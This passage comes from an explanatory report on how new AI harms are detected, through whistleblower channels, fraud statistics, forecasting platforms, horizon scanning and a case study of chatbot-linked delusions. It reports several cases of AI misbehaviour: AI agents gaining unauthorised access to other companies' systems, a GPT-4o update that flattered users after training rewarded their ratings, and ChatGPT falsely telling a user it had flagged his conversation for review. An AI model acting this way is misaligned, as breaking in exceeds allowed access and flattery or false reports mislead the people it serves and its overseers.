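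Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under this section of the law if the company identified and punished them. Early evidence of a new harm is usually limited, so this gap matters more for detection than for tracking.

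The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes the EU AI Office's online reporting tool. People with a professional connection to an AI provider can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says this group includes employees, contractors and shareholders. When the tool opened in November 2025, users depended mainly on anonymity for protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported that legal protection against retaliation was due to follow on 2 August 2026.

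The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to strengthen them. A House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would override state AI laws for three years, which might weaken the existing protection in SB 53.

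### Whether an unnamed harm qualifies

Suppose an engineer works for the company whose model runs the hypothetical meal planner. After reading a few complaints, the engineer suspects that the salt substitute the planner recommends is making people with kidney disease ill. The advice breaks no specific rule, and the company has no category for the problem.

| Route | Concerns covered | Would this one qualify? |
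|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | No |
| California's general law | Violations of law | Probably not |
| New York's general law | Violations of law and substantial, specific dangers to public health or safety | Probably, once the engineer can describe the danger |
| EU reporting tool | Breaches of the AI Act | Only if the company has also broken the Act, for example by not reporting a serious incident |
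| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Violations of law and substantial, specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security | Probably, if Congress passes it |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Suspected misalignment | Only if staff consider the advice misalignment |

The concern fails SB 53's test. The law's definition of a catastrophic risk does not include bad dietary advice, and it requires a single incident to reach a high threshold of harm. The planner's victims fall ill in different places on different days. LawAI warns that even hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened separately, whereas New York's law covers significant harm to one person.

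The EU's position is less clear. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes the tool as open to reports of harmful practices as well as suspected infringements, so the AI Office might read the engineer's report. But the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so the engineer could not count on protection.

The federal proposal comes closest to covering new harms because it does not require that a rule was broken. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not interpreted "substantial and specific" as requiring that a catastrophe has already happened. But the engineer would still have to explain the danger, and may at first have only four odd complaints and a hunch. A lawyer or support group could help the engineer decide whether that is enough. A group that heard from staff at several companies could also notice when two of them describe the same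 unfamiliar problem.

### What AI company staff have disclosed

Most of the best-known disclosures have added evidence or urgency to an existing worry. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces. They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter described no new incident, and specialists already knew about the dangers it raised.

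One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The public learned from this case how the company kept former staff quiet, but did not learn of a new harm from AI.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company attributed her departure to discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Child safety was already a well-known concern, and so was losing control of AI, the fear that led an Anthropic researcher to resign later that year. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites a Semafor report that this resignation largely motivated a bipartisan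 Senate bill, which suggests that a disclosure can change policy without revealing a new harm.

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. This report came closer to detection. Researchers had long worried about losing the ability to see how models reason, but information about a technique used in a particular model was new and specific.

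Specialists had already described every kind of harm identified in these cases. Employees may notice more than the cases show, because concerns that a company resolves internally seldom become public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how companies have repeatedly withdrawn support from a safety team over time, after which some of its members spoke out. Such people are likely to talk about neglected warnings, and therefore about risks that someone has already raised.

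### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

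OpenAI said the three safety researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company's 9 October statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not give details of the violations, but said its work required a high degree of trust.

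The researchers had published a four-page letter the day before. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. They denied leaking to The Information and denied any wrongdoing in their contacts with METR. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.
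- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting and had not completed her request to remove it.
- Balesni said he believed the company had put its near-term interests ahead of safety. The letter adds that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the evidence. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a genuine confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. SB 53 would probably not have protected disclosures to METR, because its permitted recipients do not include outside evaluators.

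The three wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They may well be right, since they had worked with these people, but they were in a dispute with the company. A count of internal reports before and after the dismissals would be better evidence, although a fall could also mean that staff had less to report. The timing was unfortunate because OpenAI's disclosure framework, which relies on employees to flag suspicions, was only two weeks old when news of the dismissals broke.

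Even a modest increase in fear could matter. Suppose that ten employees notice a danger, and each independently has a 5% chance of taking it outside the company. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If fear halves each person's chance, the result is:

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%

If the original 5% applies but only two people have noticed, it is:

1 − 0.95² = 10%

These figures are invented, and in practice colleagues influence one another. The last case most resembles a new harm, which few people recognise at first.

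### Evidence from corporate fraud

Corporate fraud offers better data on how often employees speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The 2009 text of the paper counts 216 cases, and someone other than the company's management or board revealed 152 of them. Employees revealed 17% of those 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators revealed 13% each.

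The study credits whoever started the events that exposed the fraud. For Enron, that was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower. Employees may have secretly tipped off some journalists, so the 17% credited to employees could be too low.

Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and such fraud is common in healthcare. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare cases but only 14% of cases in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had an effect. Their data cover only about two years after the Act, so they could have missed a slower effect. Still, the result is discouraging for laws such as SB 53, which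 offers protection but no reward.

Whistleblowers had good reason to fear retaliation. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. In 45% of employee cases, the whistleblower did not come forward by name.

Fraud examiners report a similar role for staff. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against the organisations they worked for. Tips led to the discovery of 43%, and employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their share of all cases was about:

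0.43 × 0.55 = 24%

The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third lasted less than six months and 5% lasted more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022), frauds lasted 12 months in organisations with hotlines and 18 months in those without. Hotlines may explain only part of the difference, because organisations that have them probably have other controls too.

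These percentages are shares of discovered frauds only. If another 200 frauds stayed hidden for every 100 discovered, employees who revealed 17 of the 100 would have revealed less than 6% of the total. An even larger share of AI harms could stay hidden, because fraud already has a name and a law against it. An employee who sees false invoices knows what they mean, and so does the person who answers the hotline, so the fraud figures mostly describe tracking.

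Fraud happens inside the company, whereas many AI harms happen to the people a developer's customers serve, so a nurse or a teacher may see the first cases long before the developer's staff do. SB 53's whistleblower section applies only to developers of the largest models, so it doesn't cover a hospital's employees. The 12-month delay in detecting fraud is also hard to apply to AI, because fraudsters lengthen it by hiding what they do, while auditors shorten it by regularly checking the accounts.

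### False alarms and confidentiality

In a 2007 version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues found that rewarding whistleblowers for exposing fraud against the government aided detection without increasing frivolous suits. AI companies could not assume the same result, because a safety concern may rest on a prediction that nobody can yet check, while a fraud claim usually concerns money that has already moved.

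Anonymity protects employees but makes their reports harder to verify. The person behind the food delivery hoax of January 2026 posed as an anonymous engineer. The EU's secure inbox helps because officials can ask for more evidence without learning the whistleblower's name. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* describes a separate channel for the general public, which requires complainants to identify themselves.

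Companies also have legitimate secrets, including security flaws and customers' conversations, and an employee who shares them carelessly can cause harm. As a compromise, SB 53 bars contracts from blocking protected reports to the authorities but lets companies restrict what staff tell journalists. However, LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken. Companies send their own incident reports to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services. If an employee and a company each reported part of a new harm, the two offices would have to compare their files before either could recognise it.

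## Forecasting platforms and horizon scanning

Employees, log searches and complaints can reveal a harm only after some sign of it exists. Forecasters and horizon scanners try to describe harms before then. Forecasting platforms collect people's estimates of how likely particular events are. In horizon scanning, organisers gather faint hints of change from many sources and ask experts which ones matter.

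### How a forecasting platform works

Each question on a forecasting platform has a resolution rule, which states what evidence will settle the answer and by what date. For example, *AI Warning Signs*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, asks whether an AI system will spread across the internet like a computer virus before 2030. The answer is yes if credible sources report that a system has copied itself onto 50 or more devices without continued human control. Forecasters give probabilities and can revise them as news arrives. Once the answer is known, the platform scores their forecasts.

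A common measure is the Brier score. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the simplest version for one question is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) provides an example. Good Judgment's forecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning in Iowa, while prices on Polymarket, a betting market, implied 43%. Turek won, so the scores were:

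Good Judgment = (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23

Polymarket = (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32

Forecasters are usually compared on their average over many questions, because anyone can be lucky once. That average can look excellent even when a forecaster dismisses the only event that mattered. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 alarming events, and one of them happens:

(99 × 0.01² + 0.99²) / 100 = 0.0099

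A perfect score is 0, so this score looks very good. A forecaster who had given the event that happened a 50% chance would score 0.0026, which is not much better.

A Brier score averages a forecaster's squared errors across questions, so a harm that nobody asked about does not affect it. If anyone on a forecasting platform detects a new harm, it is the question writer, because a good resolution rule describes a kind of event clearly enough for a stranger to look for cases. The Brier score does not measure this work, so someone who only answers other people's questions can top the rankings without identifying a new harm.

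### What forecasters got right and wrong about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament that the institute held in 2022. The 169 participants were experts on particular threats and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. On four questions about AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

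| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur. That rule would never warn anyone of a new harm, so comparing forecasters with it is a poor way to judge how well they would spot one. Accuracy was also unrelated to people's views on long-term risks such as human extinction, so a good short-term record does not show whom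 to believe about unprecedented dangers.

The institute has since set up a panel that surveys experts and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, later checked 18 months of his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's estimates. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

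Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

Some one-year forecasts were much closer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath, a maths benchmark, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking ability, was 20 percentage points too low. Underestimates like this matter for surveillance because a company that expects its models to become capable hackers next year has less reason to check whether they have already broken into something.

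Forecasting platforms generally have a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecast probabilities implied, although the study found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

### Accuracy and coverage

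All these results measure accuracy on questions that someone asked. For detection, coverage matters as much:

coverage = harms with a question written beforehand / all harms that became salient

A platform could have perfectly accurate forecasters and still have zero coverage. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an expert panel round on AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes another, on AI's overall impact on society, the arrival of human-level AI and the length of tasks that AI can complete. These subjects are useful, but a panellist who answered every question correctly would not have alerted anyone to a particular new harm.

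### Whether anyone had asked about the harms of 2025 and 2026

By mid-October 2024, well before the attack on Hugging Face, Metaculus users had asked whether an AI system would "independently" gain unauthorised access to another computer system before 2033. Forecasters put the probability at 95%. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack 21 months later.

Another question, Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), opened on 9 May 2025. Its median forecast moved between July 2028 and June 2029. When it had 14 forecasts, they implied a one-in-four chance of a break-in before 30 January 2027. If Claude's break-in of January 2026 counts, it happened about two and a half years before the earliest median.

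Forecasters had therefore foreseen the harm but expected it to happen later than it did. Even the 95% forecast gave nobody a reason to examine that month's test logs, because the deadline was years away. From January to July 2026, anyone who answered the second question was estimating the date of an event that had already happened, though neither forecasters nor Anthropic's staff knew this.

A forecasting platform relies on other sources to establish when an event has occurred, and those sources can be late or wrong. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, dates the Hugging Face breach to 22 July, but OpenAI says its agents first compromised Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

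Forecasters may have erred in the other direction on the deliberate use of AI agents to cause harm. On 14 May 2023, Metaculus (2023) opened a question about when someone would first use an agent such as Auto-GPT to do significant real-world harm. The median of 43 forecasts was 5 May 2024. A year after that date, the question was still unresolved, so either no case had qualified or nobody had ruled on one. By 2026, attackers' use of agents was familiar enough for Atherton to group it separately in the AI Incident Database's roundup. The Metaculus question had identified this harm years earlier, but forecasters stopped updating their estimates when it closed to predictions after four weeks.

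Both examples concern agents, which may reflect who writes the questions. *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, a copy of the 2033 question on another forecasting site (Manifold), says it is important to track "goal-oriented independent thought and action" in AI systems because of risks that include extinction. People with that concern are less likely to ask about harms that build up slowly in private conversations. The 2023 prediction that chatbots might feed users' delusions came from a psychiatrist writing in a medical journal.

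These questions are too few to estimate coverage. To do that, a researcher would need to list the harms that became prominent in a given period, without looking at the platforms first, and then search their archives for earlier questions about each harm. The researcher should also count the questions about harms that never occurred, since a site with enough questions would eventually cover almost everything.

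### How a resolution rule can exclude the harm

Question writers try to make the answer hard to dispute, which can narrow a question until it misses the event that prompted it. *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, a question labelled "MIT AI Risk Initiative", requires a deployed system, "not just a lab demo". The system must reach something like a power grid's controls or a private store of severe hacking tools, or help someone else do so.

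OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so the breach arguably would not count toward a yes answer. California's SB 53 has a similar problem, because the breach did not meet its damage threshold. A forecaster who answered no would score well, but readers of the forecast might conclude that such attacks were unlikely. Platforms could reduce this risk by asking several related questions with rules of varying strictness.

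### How horizon scanning works

Horizon scanners do not need to settle every issue with a yes or no. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which the organisers decide what the scan is for, identify possible signals and where to find them, monitor those sources, judge which signals are important and report to the people who must act.

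A weak signal is a piece of information that may or may not point to a larger change. One example, from a recent conservation scan, is the plastic cable that some military drones trail behind them. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) explains that crews often abandon kilometres of it, which can entangle wildlife. Nobody can yet say whether this will become a major threat or stay a local nuisance.

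Experts then reduce a long list to a short one. In the same scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 26 people scored 96 issues, discussed the 35 highest-ranked at a workshop and chose 15. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* used a related procedure. Its 27 participants each submitted two to five issues, scored the issues anonymously and could change their scores after hearing other people's reasons.

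Horizon scanning is more open-ended than a search with a list of categories, because participants can submit anything, but the ranking stage is less favourable to new harms. The biological engineering scan notes that broad issues typically score higher than specific ones because they include many smaller issues. "Unsafe health advice from AI" would probably rank above "meal planners that recommend potassium salt to people with kidney disease", although a doctor would know what to look for only from the second. The organisers tried to correct for this by framing all issues at a similar level of detail. Organisers of a scan for AI harms could also publish the issues the panel rejected, so that others could recognise a case if one appeared.

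### How often scanned issues came true

*Ten Years On* reviewed conservation scientists' first global horizon scan, from 2009, and judged that five of its 15 topics, including microplastic pollution, went on to have widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. If moderate effects count as success, the scan's precision was 11 out of 15, or 73%. However, the scanners were reviewing their own work, and this figure does not measure how many important issues they missed.

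A British scan of invasive species allows a better test because officials keep records of new arrivals. In 2013, experts listed 92 harmful species that might reach Great Britain within ten years. Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*, found that 31 of them had arrived by the end of 2022, as had 112 species that were not on the list:

precision = 31 / 92 = 34%

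recall = 31 / (31 + 112) = 22%

The recall figure understates the experts' performance, because they were trying to list only harmful species. In a quick review, Peyton and colleagues judged that 24 of the 112 unlisted arrivals may do harm and that another 22 are uncertain. Recall rises to 31 out of 55 (56%) if only the 24 count as misses, and to 31 out of 77 (40%) if the uncertain ones count too. The top of the experts' ranking was also informative, since nine of the first ten species arrived, compared with about a quarter of those ranked below 30.

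About two thirds of the 31 species had turned up in Britain before without establishing themselves, and the experts did better with species that already lived in several nearby countries. Peyton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have missed others because nobody knew the species' effects or how they might travel, or because no specialist in that group of species took part. They also cite an estimate that a quarter of invasive species worldwide had not invaded anywhere before, so no list of known invaders could have included them.

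*Trouble on the horizon* argues that ranking known species should not be called horizon scanning, because true scanning looks for emerging issues rather than particular species. In this report's terms, much of the British exercise was preparation for tracking.

The list was still useful. It included the yellow-legged hornet, which preys on pollinating insects. The *Horizon Scanning Brief Report 2025* (2025) describes how officials set up monitoring and asked the public to report sightings. The hornet first appeared in 2016, and a rapid response has kept it from becoming established.

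This kind of success makes scans hard to score. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* that people search harder for listed species and so find more of them, which makes the list look more accurate. They would rather know whether a scan reduced the damage compared with no scan. A warning that helps prevent harm can also look like a false alarm. Mongabay reports that a 2016 scan identified unregulated fishing in the central Arctic as a danger, which international agreements then partly averted.

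A Spanish health programme provides some evidence on timing, though for new technologies rather than harms. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31% of the technologies the programme flagged from its main sources received a full official assessment three years after the flag. Flagging may have prompted some of those assessments.

Annual scans are too slow for AI harms that spread within months. Sentinel, a small team of forecasters, reads the news for signs of large-scale catastrophe and publishes a weekly summary with probabilities. A weekly scan can shorten the delay after a story appears, but a team that relies on news will still miss harms that no reporter has found. Testing Sentinel's record, like testing the British list, would require counting the dangers it missed as well as those it flagged.

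### Too many candidates

AI is making forecasting questions easier to answer, but the problem of knowing what to ask remains. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that forecasting sites offer only a small selection of general-interest questions, but anyone can ask an AI forecaster their own questions.

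Language models can draft questions too, for example by turning news stories, lists of risks or users' complaints into events with resolution rules. What these questions can detect depends largely on the source material. Questions drafted from news will favour prominent harms, and those drafted from a list of risks will repeat its categories. Unusual complaints are a more promising source, though many will be mistaken or irrelevant.

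A model may also write a thousand drafts that contain only a few separate ideas. In 2024, Miles and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot about weak signals of disease outbreaks, then about signals that an outbreak would spread further, and got practically identical answers. Newer models may do better, but they could still repeat themselves in this way.

Reviewers would then have to choose among the questions. If a model drafted 500 a week and each took five minutes to assess, the work would take about 42 hours a week. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval*, tested software that puts the most relevant documents first. In theory, reviewers could find 95% of the relevant documents while reading about 65% fewer. In practice, they do not know when they have reached 95%, and the saving fell to 20% with a rule for deciding when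 to stop. At those rates, the 42 hours would fall to about 15 in theory and 33 in practice.

The software could also hinder detection by ranking reports of unfamiliar harms near the bottom. It needs at least three documents that a person has marked as relevant, and it ranks the others by how closely they resemble the marked ones. A companion tool for news ranks articles by their position in Google's results and by how many of the user's searches found them, which favours stories on subjects the user already had in mind.

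Ranking the candidates by an AI forecaster's probabilities would create a different problem, because it would put unlikely events near the end of a reviewer's list even though some of them happen. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution not long afterward.

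## Chatbot-linked delusions, 2020 to 2025: which channel saw them first

In 2025 people around the world described friends and relatives who had developed delusions (fixed false beliefs) during long conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. Some believed they had awakened a conscious machine, and others believed they had made a discovery that would save the world. Journalists called this "AI psychosis", although *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the psychiatric literature, notes that it is not an established diagnosis. Signs of the harm arrived through most of the channels described so far, so it is possible to compare when people in each one understood them.

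### Warnings before 2025

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, an app called Replika used OpenAI's language model to offer chatbot companions. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed the companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

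OpenAI staff disagreed about whether to let Replika continue. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This is fair for emotional dependence and dangerous advice, but the staff's reported concerns in 2020 did not include delusions.

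The first case may be that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Melley (2023), in *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*, reports that a chatbot "girlfriend" had encouraged him. According to Transformer's *A roundup of AI psychosis stories*, court records show that he believed the chatbot was an angel. Both public databases added the case from 2023 press coverage, the OECD as *AI Chatbot Encouraged Attempted Assassination of Queen Elizabeth II* (2023) and the AI Incident Database as *Incident 569*. Both entries' titles describe an assassination plot, so they would not have helped a reader looking for delusions.

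In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted the harm in an editorial for *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He had tried chatbots himself and had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Chatbots seem alive although users know they are machines, and Østergaard thought this contradiction could fuel delusions, especially if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas (summarised in Dolan, 2025, *ChatGPT psychosis?*).

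No cases had been verified yet, so he invented examples. In one, a person believed they and ChatGPT had devised a plan that would save the planet's climate. Less than two years later, a woman told Futurism that her husband believed he and the chatbot had to rescue the planet from climate disaster (*People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions*, 2025).

Anyone could have used the editorial to look for cases, and Østergaard urged clinicians to learn about chatbots so they could recognise the symptoms. But the editorial had only about 100 views a month until May 2025. After that, he received emails from users, relatives and journalists about similar episodes, which he described in a second editorial in August 2025.

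### The update that passed its tests

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". Recognition would require someone to write down what the cases had in common, and Kwon did not say whether anyone did.

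The next month, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update performed on each check before release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |
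| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

The update was sycophantic partly because of how OpenAI had trained it. In training, a model learns to produce responses that receive high scores. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial also measured what users liked, so flattery could improve the result of a check that should have exposed it.

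A sycophancy test was feasible at the time. A researcher described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic built a test in 2022, and OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process.

Accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, staff had detected and named the fault before release, and managers overruled them because the measurements looked good. OpenAI accepts that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

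OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained about ChatGPT's flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

Users had exposed the sycophancy within days, but recognising that hazard is different from recognising the delusions it might encourage. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI mentioned risks to mental health and emotional over-reliance but not delusions. The withdrawal also restored a late-March version that Altman had described as too sycophantic.

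One death suggests that the withdrawn update was not the whole problem. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders. In April he came to believe that he had contacted a conscious being inside OpenAI's software, and later that the company had murdered her. Police shot him dead on 25 April after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. The update's release finished that same day, so his delusions had probably begun under an earlier version.

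### What OpenAI was looking for

In early 2025, OpenAI's team for investigating harmful use was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so it did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and became convinced he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full conversation, told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much, but had not connected them to the rest of its safety work.

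Brooks also reported his experience to OpenAI's support staff, who sent largely generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. ChatGPT had falsely told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. Another user's mother tried to contact OpenAI through the app about her son's crisis and told Futurism that she received no answer. People had also posted their delusions on OpenAI's forums.

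OpenAI's most open-ended study was with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024. Researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. One researcher described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and their conversations sometimes included pet names and discussions of AI consciousness.

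However, the monthlong study was too small to find a rare harm reliably. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share applied to the 981 participants, the chance that the group included at least one such person would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0007)⁹⁸¹ ≈ 50%

One such person would still not have revealed a pattern.

### From a Reddit thread to an official count

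The earliest prominent user account of chatbot-linked delusions was a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". The thread prompted the first major press report, *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (Klee, 2025), which Rolling Stone published on 4 May. The OECD's monitor created an entry from this coverage, *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (OECD, 2025), dated 20 May.

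More reports followed in June, including a New York Times story on the 13th. According to the story, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, ChatGPT had been directing users to take their supposed discoveries to journalists and outside experts. Reporters were therefore hearing directly from the people affected, much as OpenAI's leaders had in March.

The AI Incident Database's first entry on chatbot-linked delusions appears to be *Incident 1106*, dated 13 June. It combines four press reports, and software classified it as "overreliance and unsafe use". The entry clearly describes chatbots that reinforced delusions, but the same category would also include a student who trusted a wrong answer.

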